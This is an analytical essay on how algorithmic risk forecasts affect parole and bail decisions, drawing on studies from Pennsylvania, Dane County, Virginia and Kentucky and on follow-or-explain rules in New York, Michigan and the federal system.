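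The tool is a random forest, a collection of many decision trees. Each tree sorts prisoners by a series of questions about their records. The trees differ because the method gives each one a different random selection of past cases and predictors. Each tree votes for an outcome, and the outcome with the most votes becomes the forecast. Berk and Fink (2016) give the number of predictors as 15 in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, a longer report on the same project.

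Each prisoner received one of three forecasts: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for some other crime, or no arrest. Violent crimes ranged from murder, rape and arson to simple assault. Each forecast came with a reliability level, based on how consistently the algorithm made the same forecast for that prisoner despite its built-in randomness. Reliability was scored from 0 to 1, and the designers called scores below 0.4 low, scores from 0.4 to 0.5 medium and scores above 0.5 high. Reliability is different from accuracy, because the algorithm can consistently make the same wrong forecast.

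The three-way forecast gives commissioners more information than a single probability of any arrest would. A man who is likely to be caught with drugs and a man who is likely to commit a robbery could have the same overall risk of arrest, but a board worried mainly about violence would want to treat them differently. Berk expected a forecast of arrest to make parole less likely, especially if the forecast was of violence, but only when it was reliable enough for commissioners to take notice.

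### Decisions with and without the forecasts

The forecasts came into use gradually. In the second half of 2012, some prisoners had their interviews before staff could produce a forecast. The researchers still calculated forecasts for these prisoners, but too late for the board to see them. The researchers could then compare prisoners whose forecasts the commissioners had seen with those whose forecasts they had not. If only the timing of the data determined which group a prisoner was in, the comparison would be close to a randomised experiment.

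Berk concentrated on the 14,283 prisoners who had served their minimum sentence and were up for parole for the first time. The board paroled 58 percent of those whose forecasts it had seen and 62 percent of the rest. With so many cases, a difference of 4 percentage points is statistically significant, but Berk considered it too small to matter much. He noted that changes in the board's membership or in the mix of prisoners could produce or reverse it.

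A flaw in the comparison may account for much of the difference. When staff introduced the forecasts, they gave priority to prisoners flagged as serving time for a violent offence. Among all 35,842 prisoners in the data, 54 percent of those with forecasts available had the flag, compared with 34 percent of those without. The board paroled 52 percent of flagged prisoners and 62 percent of the rest. On these figures alone, the release rate should have been about 59 percent without forecasts and 57 percent with them, even if no commissioner read a forecast. The actual rates for all prisoners were 61 and 58 percent, so the uneven share of flagged prisoners could explain two of the three points.

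The groups may also have differed in who decided their cases. By convention, board members interviewed people convicted of violent offences, while hearing examiners, who are board staff, interviewed certain people convicted of non-violent ones. According to Berk and Fink, the examiners did not receive forecasts until March 2013. Most other recorded characteristics, such as age, race and scores on older risk instruments, were similar in the two groups.

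To deal with the imbalance, Berk reported results separately for prisoners with and without the flag. The table shows the percentage of first-time candidates whom the board paroled. "Unseen" means the forecast arrived too late.

| Current offence | Forecast | High reliability, unseen | High reliability, seen | Medium reliability, unseen | Medium reliability, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent | Violent arrest | 54 | 39 | 55 | 51 |
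| Non-violent | Other arrest | 51 | 52 | 59 | 54 |
| Non-violent | No arrest | 70 | 73 | 70 | 69 |
| Violent | Violent arrest | 40 | 41 | 61 | 43 |
| Violent | Other arrest | 47 | 45 | 45 | 41 |
| Violent | No arrest | 58 | 60 | 56 | 61 |

The top row shows the clearest sign of influence. Among people with a non-violent offence and a highly reliable forecast of violence, the board paroled 54 percent when it did not see the forecasts and 39 percent when it did. One would expect advice to matter most in these cases, because the forecast gave commissioners a reason to worry that the offence did not. For people whose current offence was violent, an equally reliable forecast of violence made no difference, perhaps because the commissioners were already worried.

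But a single row is weak evidence. Berk's significance tests compare parole rates between the three forecasts within a group, so they do not show whether the fall from 54 to 39 percent could be due to chance. The table has 12 such comparisons, and another shows an even larger fall, from 61 to 43 percent, among people with a violent offence and a forecast of only medium reliability. Where reliability was low, parole rates were not consistently related to the forecast, whether or not the board had seen it.

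The columns for unseen forecasts show that, even without the forecasts, the board was much more likely to parole people who the algorithm predicted would stay out of trouble. The board had been developing guidelines and risk instruments for decades, and these drew on much the same records as the algorithm. Berk found no evidence that the overall pattern of release changed during this period.

In another check, which gave a similar result, Berk trained one model to predict the board's decisions from the usual contents of the file and a second with the forecasts added. Both classified about 70 percent of decisions correctly, and in both the strongest predictors were behaviour in prison and the older risk measures. However, Berk and Fink found that the forecasts, once included, accounted for a substantial part of the association between the other predictors and parole. The two findings are compatible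 if the forecasts mostly reflected information the commissioners already had.

### Did different people get parole?

The release rate could stay the same even if forecasts changed many decisions, provided that as many prisoners gained parole as lost it. Nobody can observe the board deciding the same case both with and without a forecast, so Berk estimated how its decisions would have differed. He trained a model on decisions that the board made with forecasts and applied it to 5,153 people whom the board had considered without them. The model predicted denial for 17 percent of the people the board had paroled and parole for 48 percent of those it had denied. Berk warned against taking the figures literally but inferred that the forecasts might well have changed a substantial number of decisions, more often in favour of release.

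This inference is weaker than it looks. If the board had paroled 62 percent of these people, the two figures imply that about 29 percent of decisions would have changed. But the model was correct about 70 percent of the time, so it would disagree with about 30 percent of actual decisions even if the forecasts had changed none of them. The projection also implies a release rate of about 70 percent with forecasts, but the actual rate was 58 percent.

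Berk and Fink used a better method, training one model on decisions made with forecasts and another on decisions made without them, then comparing the two models' predictions for the same people. The predictions differed in about 13 percent of cases. The model trained on decisions with forecasts predicted parole for 18 percent of the people for whom the other predicted refusal, and refusal for 11 percent of those for whom the other predicted parole. This comparison removes most of the error in the earlier calculation, but perhaps not all of it, because two models trained on different samples of cases will give different predictions for some people even if the board has not changed. Training two models on random halves of the cases without forecasts would have shown how much difference to expect from chance.

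### Re-arrests before and after

Berk compared what 10,381 parolees did in the two years after their release. The board had paroled all of them at their first hearing, some in 2011 and 2012 and others in 2013, when it had forecasts for nearly everyone.

A plain comparison of the two periods would be misleading if re-arrest rates were already rising or falling. Berk therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden break at a cut-off. In a typical application, a school might give extra lessons to everyone who scores below 50 on a test, and researchers would compare pupils on either side of 50. Here the cut-off is the date when most cases began to have forecasts. The model for violent arrests is

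log(probability of a violent arrest ÷ probability of no arrest) = a + b × threshold + c × date

where "threshold" is 0 for hearings before the cut-off and 1 for later ones. The term with c captures a steady trend over time, and b captures any jump at the cut-off. A second equation of the same form covers non-violent arrests.

The estimate of b was −0.42 for violent arrests and −0.21 for non-violent ones. These estimates are in log odds, so the odds of a violent arrest after the cut-off were 0.66 times what the trend predicted, and the odds of a non-violent arrest were 0.81 times. Both results were statistically significant.

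Odds can make changes look larger than they are. Just before the cut-off, for every 100 parolees without a new arrest, about 5 had a violent arrest and 48 had a non-violent one, so about 35 percent of parolees had a new arrest. Applying the two multipliers lowers that share to about 30 percent, and the share with a violent arrest from 3.3 to 2.3 percent. A fall of 5 points would be a considerable effect for a tool that only gives advice.

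The design's weakness is that its cut-off is a date, so people with hearings in 2013 differ from people with hearings in 2011 in whatever else changed in between, including policing, supervision and prison programmes. The straight-line trend accounts only for steady changes. Berk knew of no other reform at the time, and neither the board nor the corrections department mentioned one, but he said their practices kept changing and accepted that other changes could have inflated the estimate. The state had also been under political pressure since 2008 to identify violent prisoners more reliably. Berk suggested that the discussions and training around the forecasts may have led commissioners to read the ordinary file more carefully, in which case the project would have contributed to the effect but the forecasts themselves might not have.

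The forecasts also arrived over several months, so there was no sharp cut-off. Berk tried four cut-off dates between October 2012 and January 2013 and got similar results. This suggests that the choice of date did not drive the results, but it also means that the data cannot tie the drop closely to the arrival of the forecasts.

A jump is hard to separate from a trend when both depend on the date. Berk and Fink report a correlation of more than 0.80 between the threshold and the date, which made key standard errors almost four times as large. Small changes in how they modelled the trend could change the size of the estimated effect considerably, though usually not its direction. They also plotted a smooth curve of the share of all parolees with a new arrest, which rose slowly and then turned down around the time the forecasts were introduced, always staying between about 33 and 36 percent.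 If a model allows only one steady slope, a gentle turn like this can look like a sudden drop. They therefore tested curved trends, which did not fit the data better.

If the forecasts caused the fall, one might expect to see it among other prisoners too. Berk and Fink ran the same analysis for three further groups and found no statistically significant change in any of them. Among non-violent prisoners on faster routes to parole, the estimated odds of re-arrest fell for both violent and non-violent crimes. Among people the board had previously refused, the estimated odds fell for violent arrests and rose slightly for others. Among people returning after a failed parole, they rose for both, by 66 percent for violent arrests under supervision. These groups were smaller, so the analysis could have missed real effects. With all four groups combined, the odds of a violent arrest under supervision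 fell by 34 percent and those of a non-violent arrest by 9 percent, both statistically significant.

The fall in re-arrests also seems too large for the change in decisions to explain. The comparison of models suggests that the forecasts led the board to replace 11 of every 100 parolees with other people. For that change to reduce arrests by 5 per 100 parolees, the 11 who stayed in prison would have needed a re-arrest rate about 45 percentage points higher than their replacements, such as 70 percent against 25. Berk projected a far smaller difference. Of the people who switched from denial to release, 37 percent had a forecast of no arrest, compared with 30 percent of those who switched from release to denial. He raised the worry that the fall might be "too good to be true" and replied that the data on decisions came from the months when the board was still getting used to the forecasts.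 The board may well have relied on them more in 2013, but the study did not measure this.

### What following the forecasts might have achieved

Berk states that 58 percent of people paroled after their first hearing were arrested again within two years. He projected that the figure would have been about 27 percent if the board had released only people forecast to have no arrest.

The 58 percent figure does not match the rest of the study. For the same type of prisoner and the same length of follow-up, the analysis of re-arrests gives base rates of 3.6 percent for violent arrests and 29 percent for non-violent ones, or about 33 percent in total. Those rates cover arrests under supervision, but counting all arrests does not explain the difference, since Berk and Fink's rates of 4.9 and 28 percent also add up to about 33 percent.

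The 58 percent figure may rest on a broader definition of arrest. Parole agents can arrest people for breaking the conditions of their release, and Berk and Fink treated such arrests separately from those in state police records, so a figure that included them would be higher. The 58 percent could also come from the earlier cohorts that the researchers used to build the tool, although the rate would then have had to fall by 25 points before starting to rise again in 2011. It may also be a mistake, since 58 percent is the share of prisoners whom the board paroled when it had the forecasts. Berk does not explain the discrepancy, and the published figures are not enough to resolve it.

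How much the tool could reduce re-arrests depends heavily on which starting rate is correct. A fall from 58 to 27 percent would cut the re-arrest rate by more than half. If the true starting point was 33 percent and the projected 27 percent used the same definition, the cut would be less than a fifth. Berk also wrote that the board had achieved roughly half of the projected reduction, but the estimated fall from 35 to 30 percent of parolees is a relative reduction of about 14 percent, closer to a quarter of what he projected.

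The projection also leaves out the loss of liberty. If Pennsylvania's board had released only people forecast to have no arrests, it might have paroled far fewer than the roughly 60 percent it was paroling. A fair test would have compared arrest rates with the number of releases held constant, as the New York simulation did.

### A randomised trial in bail hearings

Randomly choosing which cases come with a score avoids most of Pennsylvania's difficulties. Researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab did this for bail hearings in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The official at these hearings, whom most accounts of the experiment call a judge, decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash.

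The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and eight or so facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violence. A separate formula uses these results to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. Staff numbered the cases in order of arrival. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the judge received the assessment only if the case number was even. The judge was free to ignore it when deciding on bail.

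*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations, using interim data on 1,891 people. The decision matched the recommendation in about 75.5 percent of cases when the judge saw the assessment and in 69.9 percent when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The rest would have happened anyway, so the 75.5 percent rate overstates how often the judge deferred to the tool. The overall share of signature bonds was almost identical in the two groups, at about 75 percent.

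The trial could also show whether the decisions became more accurate. A false positive here is a person who had to deposit cash but would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe how that person would have behaved, but they can still compare the two groups because cases were assigned at random. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people in each group would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows this number, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. The judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these people without the assessment and to 62 with it. Researchers can count both numbers because these people were released and behaved well. They can therefore tell that the assessment prevented two false positives per 100 cases, even without knowing how many remained.

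Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real data and found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or the overall error rate. The recommendations were so often too harsh that the judge's unaided decisions were preferable for new violent crime, even if needless cash bail was treated as only about a third as bad as a missed offence.

The final results agree with the interim ones. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the assessment moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the judge saw the assessment, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. Yet 28 percent of people in the assessment group committed a new offence, compared with 27 percent in the other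 group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The assessment may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where rates of missed court dates rose only slightly with the score. Cash bail may also have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not after depositing a small amount of cash. For the other 95 percent, the judge's choice between the two made no difference, so no score could have improved the outcome.

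That second explanation does not apply to parole. Someone who is refused parole stays in prison and cannot commit crimes in the community until release, so a changed parole decision has a more direct effect on crime than a changed bail decision. The scores' modest effect on judges' decisions is more relevant to parole. Parole commissioners usually have a thick file and an interview, so a score may add even less. However, the same judge could hear cases with and without the assessment. If judges applied what they learned from the scores to the other cases, the trial would understate the scores' influence.

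### When people depart from the score

Low compliance with risk scores is a problem only if the overrides are bad. A commissioner who releases a prisoner with a high score because a stroke has left the prisoner unable to walk is using the score as defenders of non-binding advice intend. But the same freedom lets another commissioner override a low score because the prisoner seemed sullen.

Evidence from bail suggests that some judges are better than others at overriding an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations, some of whom did better than the algorithm. The researchers collected further details from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, and found that these helped to predict the decisions of the judges who did better.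 Those judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges involving an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one does little to predict misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that information the algorithm lacks improves decisions only when people pick out the parts that matter. An average effect of zero could therefore mean that some parole commissioners improve on a score while others do worse.

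In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk instrument in sentencing to identify low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations. The defendant's age, employment and marital status were associated with more lenient departures, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Judges' discretion thus introduced a racial difference that the recommendations could not account for. The instrument's influence also declined over time, contrary to the fear that judges would come to rely on it.

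Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This is close to what the legislature wanted, so the overrides appear to have blocked much of the reform. The simulation may understate the increase in crime because of selective labels. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

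Advice can also introduce a disparity that the decision-makers would not have created themselves. For example, California's psychologists, who set risk levels partly by subjective judgment, might rate 40 of every 100 Black prisoners as high risk, compared with 30 of every 100 white prisoners. If commissioners then granted parole to 10 percent of prisoners rated high risk and 50 percent of everyone else, regardless of race, they would release 34 percent of the Black prisoners and 38 percent of the white ones. An audit that compared only prisoners with the same rating would find no disparity, because the commissioners treated those prisoners alike. To judge the gap, an auditor would have to check whether the ratings predict violence equally well for both groups, and selective labels would make that hard to do for the people the board kept in prison.

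Studies that pool results from many settings suggest that risk tools have small effects, though the size is uncertain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies, which associated risk tools with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the analysts rated the overall evidence as weak. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but they were still considerably less accurate than the algorithm's own predictions.

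Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judged the effects of algorithmic advice on bail and sentencing to be modest at most, and they found no sign that judges were substituting it for their own thinking. Good studies exist for only a few tools, nearly all of them in American courts. The effects might be larger for a parole board that had a more accurate tool, or whose commissioners trusted it more.

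## Recommendations a board must follow or explain

A legislature can give a risk score more than advisory weight by requiring commissioners to follow the score's recommendation or explain why they did not. This follow-or-explain rule discourages departures because giving reasons takes effort and departing exposes commissioners to criticism.

Someone also has to choose the cut-off at which a prediction becomes a recommendation, and that choice matters more when the board must follow or explain the recommendation than when the prediction is only advice.

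### The cost of departing

A simple model makes explicit the burden of departing from a recommendation. It adapts the model that Albright (2025) built for bail judges in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Suppose a commissioner believes that a prisoner has a probability p of a new arrest if released. An arrest would cost the commissioner L, in concern for the victim and in blame. Keeping the prisoner locked up costs D, for the lost liberty and the expense. Without a recommendation, the commissioner denies parole when p × L is greater than D. If the guidelines recommend release, denying parole has an extra cost, c, which includes the work of writing reasons, the risk of reversal and the criticism for departing. The commissioner now denies parole only if

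p × L − D > c

If the guidelines recommend denial, the commissioner grants parole only if

D − p × L > c

The left side of each line is the expected gain from departing from the recommendation. The value of c is near zero when the recommendation is purely advisory and larger than any possible gain when it is binding.

Suppose L is 100 and D is 30. A commissioner without a recommendation then denies parole to anyone whose risk is above 30 percent. The table gives the commissioner's cut-offs for different values of c.

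| Cost of departing (c) | Guidelines recommend release: commissioner denies if risk is | Guidelines recommend denial: commissioner releases if risk is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 30% | below 30% |
| 10 | above 40% | below 20% |
| 30 | above 60% | never |
| 70 | never | never |

With c at 10, the commissioner follows the recommendation whenever he puts the risk between 20 and 40 percent. Suppose the guidelines recommend release for 100 prisoners, and he puts 60 of them below 30 percent, 25 between 30 and 40, and 15 above 40. Under pure advice, he denies parole to the 40 prisoners above 30 percent. With c at 10 and the same risk estimates, he denies it only to the 15 above 40.

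The 25 additional releases are an improvement only if the score predicts these men's arrests more accurately than the commissioner does. Keeping them in prison produces a loss of 750 in the model's units. Releasing them produces a loss of 875 if their true arrest rate is 35 percent, but only 500 if it is 20 percent.

The same duty can also be stronger in one direction. In the example, a burden of 30 makes a recommendation to deny binding, but a recommendation to release becomes binding only at 70. This is because a commissioner who holds a harmless prisoner loses at most 30, while one who releases a prisoner certain to reoffend is 70 worse off than if he had denied parole. The more commissioners fear a crime by a parolee, the harder it is for a rule to make them release someone they distrust.

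A recommendation to release can also influence the commissioner even if explaining a departure from it takes no effort. If following the recommendation reduces the commissioner's blame for a release that goes wrong, L might fall from 100 to 75. The commissioner would then tolerate a risk of 40 percent instead of 30, the same as with a c of 10.

### The federal grid of the 1970s

The federal parole board adopted guidelines in the form of a grid. The rows were levels of offence severity, and the columns were bands of the Salient Factor Score, a measure of the prisoner's outlook on parole. Higher scores meant a better outlook. Each cell gave the range of months a prisoner would customarily serve. For an adult with a moderately severe offence, such as car theft, and a "very good" score of 9 to 11, the range was 12 to 16 months.

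Regulations of the U.S. Parole Commission (2014), the board's successor, describe the score as an aid in judging whether a prisoner will obey the law if released. The grid thus separated risk from the seriousness of the crime and gave each a fixed influence on the recommendation.

The rule covered any departure from the range, whether the release date was earlier or later. In the 2008 edition of the guidelines, the U.S. Parole Commission called the ranges for prisoners who had behaved well in prison "merely guidelines" and allowed decisions above or below them where circumstances warranted. In the 1970s, the officials hearing a case could also use their own judgment to override the score itself if they specified their basis.

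The guidelines also gave panels a less conspicuous way to depart from them, because unusual circumstances could justify a different severity rating. A panel that wanted to hold the car thief longer could move him to a more severe row and pick a date within that row's range. Counting only dates outside the range would miss this kind of departure. Time served is a better measure of compliance than the grant rate, which would show little, because the guidelines recommended a length of time.

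An error in the record is more serious when a score carries this much weight. Before the first hearing, the U.S. Board of Parole gave prisoners a form to present their own version of the facts behind the score. A federal appeals court also ruled in 1974 that the Administrative Procedure Act applied to the board, which therefore had to announce proposed rules and invite comments. This let outsiders dispute the grid itself as well as its use in a single case.

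The U.S. Parole Commission later tried to limit how far a decision could depart from the guidelines. Its 2000 rulemaking for prisoners from the District of Columbia required departures to be consistent with the guidelines' result for other prisoners of equivalent risk. If commissioners thought a prisoner was more dangerous than his score suggested, they could treat him like prisoners at that higher level of risk, but they could not hold him longer than those prisoners.

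### New York's duty to explain denials

New York once had its own grid, which set out the customary time served before release. The New York Appellate Division held that the grid was not a rigid policy for every prisoner regardless of circumstances. When the board later began using COMPAS, it left commissioners free to decide what to do with the scores. A prisoner's lawyer complained at oral argument in the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Linares* (2015) that commissioners could use COMPAS "in any manner they wish".

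The 2017 regulation gave the scores more weight, but it requires an explanation only for denials that depart from them. In the model, c is therefore positive for such denials and zero for grants. With c at 10, a commissioner would deny parole to a prisoner with low scores only if the risk exceeded 40 percent, and would treat a prisoner with high scores as before. The regulation can therefore shift decisions only towards release, which may suit a board whose members have stronger personal motives to deny parole than to grant it.

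It can be unclear when the duty to explain applies. COMPAS rates a prisoner on several scales and does not recommend release or denial, so someone has to decide when a denial "departs" from the scores. If a prisoner scores low on risk of violence but high on need for drug treatment, a panel could argue that its denial is consistent with the second score even if it conflicts with the first.

A panel could also accept that a prisoner is low risk but deny parole because release would play down the seriousness of his crime, which is a separate question under New York's statute. It could then claim that it had not departed from the scores. If courts accepted this argument, the duty to explain would not apply in the cases where commissioners have most reason to pass over a low score, such as old murder convictions. A bill in the New York State Assembly would partly address this by forbidding the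 board to depart from the assessment solely because of the offence and by letting courts review its reasons for departing.

The prisoner is the first person who can check the explanation. The New York State Board of Parole (2017) must give its reasons for a denial in "factually individualized and non-conclusory terms". Courts can then examine those reasons if the prisoner sues.

In Laqueur and Copus's figures, the release rate rose from about 20 percent to 31 percent in 2017 and 43 percent in 2018. The regulation cannot explain most of the initial rise because it took effect on 27 September 2017. If the rate had stayed at 20 percent until then, and hearings were spread evenly over the year, the board would have had to release 64 percent of prisoners in the last three months to reach 31 percent for the year. The six commissioners the governor appointed in 2017 are a more likely cause. The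 regulation and the appointments may both have contributed to the further rise in 2018, but the yearly rates are not enough to separate their effects.

### Michigan's closed list of reasons

Michigan has the strictest of these rules. A prisoner's guideline score reflects his offence, criminal record, conduct and work in prison programmes, and may include his age and a statistical risk screening. The State Appellate Defender Office's *Navigating Through the Appeal of A Parole Decision* lists the score bands, and the Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953*, as amended in 2018, attaches a duty to two of them.

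| Score | Probability of parole | What the board may do | Next review after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 or more | High | Grant parole, or deny it in writing for one of 11 listed reasons | Within one year |
| −12 to +2 | Average | Grant or deny parole without having to justify a departure | Within one year |
| −13 or less | Low | Deny parole, or grant it in writing for "substantial and compelling objective reasons" | Within two years |

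The duty applies to both grants and denials, but only denials are limited to a closed list of reasons. The board can postpone the next review for up to five years if a majority of its members sign a waiver based on harm to the victim.

"High probability of parole" is the name of a band and does not mean that the prisoner will probably succeed. According to *Why the Legislature Must Define "Substantial and Compelling Reasons" for Parole Denials*, a paper by the advocacy group Citizens Alliance on Prisons and Public Spending, a prisoner reaches this band only if his risk of an assaultive offence is at most 5 percent. A board that tolerates more risk might therefore release some prisoners outside the band.

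Michigan had required written reasons for departures since 1992, but the older law did not define a sufficient reason. In the Michigan Court of Appeals case *In re Parole of Brian Lee Todd*, the board had denied parole in 2008 to a man who scored +11, well above the threshold for the high band. It said he showed no empathy or remorse, needed more insight and had identified risk factors irrelevant to his offence. Campaigners believed such denials were common. Safe & Just Michigan's *Objective Parole Reform for Low-Risk Offenders* (2018) argued that the board defined its reasons very loosely, and Levine and Kettunen's *Paroling people who committed serious crimes* (2014) found that many prisoners denied parole had favourable scores.

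For people in the high band, the 2018 amendment replaced this open standard with a list of grounds for denying parole. The board may deny parole to a prisoner who has a record of continuing serious misconduct, refuses a required programme, or has threatened to harm someone. It may also do so if he faces a felony charge, is a suspect in an active investigation, has not finished a programme that he can take only in prison, or has an inadequate release plan. The list also includes a psychological evaluation from the past three years that found a high risk to public safety, and new, verified evidence of substantial harm to a victim. It does not include the seriousness of the original crime or lack of remorse.

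These limits apply only to offences committed on or after 12 December 2018, and the list never applies to people serving life sentences. The board will still apply the older standard to someone who committed a robbery in 2017 and received 10 to 20 years. Prisoners with the longest sentences, whose cases tend to be the hardest, will therefore be the last to benefit from the list.

In Michigan, a court may reverse a grant of parole even when the board has followed the guidelines, because a prosecutor or victim can appeal. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Parole of McBrayer* (2023), a man serving 20 to 40 years for sexually abusing his stepdaughter had a score of +11. The board granted him parole in 2011, 2015 and 2018, and courts reversed each grant. They also reversed a fourth grant, which the supreme court then restored.

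If commissioners expect an appeal to burden them by an amount a, they will deny parole to someone in the high band whenever p × L − D is greater than c − a. When a equals c, the two cancel and the recommendation has no more force than advice. The supreme court probably reduced a when it held that a good reason to depart from the guidelines does not by itself oblige the board to depart. The board did not have to explain a decision to follow the guidelines.

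As another check, the corrections department must report to lawmakers every year how many people in the high band were granted parole, how many were refused, and how often the board relied on each of the 11 reasons. The department must tell lawmakers immediately if it changes the number of points needed for the high band. Otherwise it could reduce departures just by raising the threshold, since the board doesn't have to give a special explanation for denying parole to a prisoner with an average score.

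These yearly counts would show how often the board departs, which the parole totals do not. The Michigan Department of Corrections (2025) recorded 5,287 paroles in the first ten months of 2025, against 5,066 in the same months of 2024, but its figures don't include how many prisoners the board considered, so the 4 percent increase could come from more cases, better scores or greater compliance. The 2018 amendment may have had only a small effect, because Safe & Just Michigan (2018), which had campaigned for it, said when the governor signed it that it codified the board's current practice.

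Grant rates from other states also don't show how often a board departs from its guidelines. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective* (2025) found that some states granted parole to more than three-quarters of applicants and others to barely a quarter. Suppose two boards each grant parole to 40 of 100 applicants and never release anyone against a recommendation. If the guidelines recommended release for 45 people in one state and 90 in the other, the first board departed from the guidelines 5 times and the second 50 times.

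### What a recommendation did to Kentucky's judges

The most careful measurement of a follow-or-explain rule comes from bail. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used a single checklist scored from 0 to 24, and court officers told judges only whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as brief as saying "flight risk" over the phone.

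Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from this period. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so Albright used them as the comparison group. Relative to them, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received bail without a money condition rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent.

Kentucky calculated the scores the same way throughout, so a better prediction cannot explain the rise. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how much this mattered using the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in leniency at that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio of the first to the second suggests that judges already used the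 levels in about 80 percent of cases before the law.

At the boundary between moderate and high risk, the recommendation changes along with the risk level, and the gap in leniency there grew from 6.5 to 12.7 percentage points. After allowing for the effect of judges newly hearing the risk levels, Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 points to the recommendation. Judges were lenient in only 16 percent of cases just above the boundary, so the recommendation increased leniency near it by roughly 30 to 40 percent.

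Another test covered defendants with only misdemeanour charges and a score of zero. Judges could easily see that these defendants were low risk, yet the rate of lenient decisions rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent. The recommendation had changed decisions without giving judges any new information about the defendant.

Albright's explanation is that the legislature had given judges a defense against blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point to the recommendation. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2023), adds that judges face worse consequences for a mistake if they went against a recommendation. After a man released on low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

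The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Albright compares it with only one alternative, that recommendations merely convey information. Judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was easier than giving even a brief reason. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the earlier rates are less precise.

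Evidence from elections gives the blame explanation some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges, found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before competitive partisan elections. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Parole commissioners are usually appointed by a governor, but they may feel similar pressure after a notorious crime. The same rule that protects them from blame for releasing low-risk prisoners would then make them more reluctant to release anyone with a recommendation of denial.

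Kentucky's judges still rejected the lenient recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied. Adding the 15-point rise to the earlier 31 percent gives a leniency rate of 46 percent in those cases. One reason is that the legislature had asked for a large change. About 90 percent of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been lenient in only 32 percent of all cases. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at a score of 4 instead of 14.

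The effect on releases was smaller still. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Many defendants can pay money bail and leave jail anyway, so a more lenient type of bail does not always change whether they are free. Prisoners cannot pay for parole, so the gap between the effect on decisions and the effect on releases should be narrower there.

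In slides on the study, Albright reports that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. This finding deserves less confidence than the average effect because the main text of the 2025 paper contains no results by race. It also does not establish why judges did this. They might have overestimated the risk of Black defendants, feared more blame for releasing them, or responded to facts about the cases that were not included in the score.

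A recommendation can make judges more lenient to both Black and white defendants and still widen the gap between them. Suppose judges were lenient to 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white defendants with the same score. If a recommendation raised these numbers to 40 and 50, a gap of 10 percentage points would open. Michigan forbids its parole board to use race as a reason to depart from a recommendation, but the yearly report on departures does not have to break them down by race, so lawmakers could miss a similar pattern there.

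### When the reasons become boilerplate

Stock phrases let boards write reasons with almost no effort, and boards do reuse them. The Virginia Parole Board's *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics* (2024) ranks the ten most frequent grounds for refusal, which include a history of violence and the board's view that the prisoner should serve more of his sentence. In February 2024 the board considered 197 prisoners and refused 193. The ranked grounds are reasons for refusing parole in general, not for departing from a recommendation, but a reluctant panel could use the same kind of phrase for either purpose.

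In *Matter of Partee v Evans*, a New York case about a parole denial that predated the 2017 regulation, the board noted the prisoner's COMPAS assessment, his rehabilitative efforts, his risks and needs, and "all other required" factors. That wording would fit almost any prisoner, and a reader could not tell from it how the scores affected the result.

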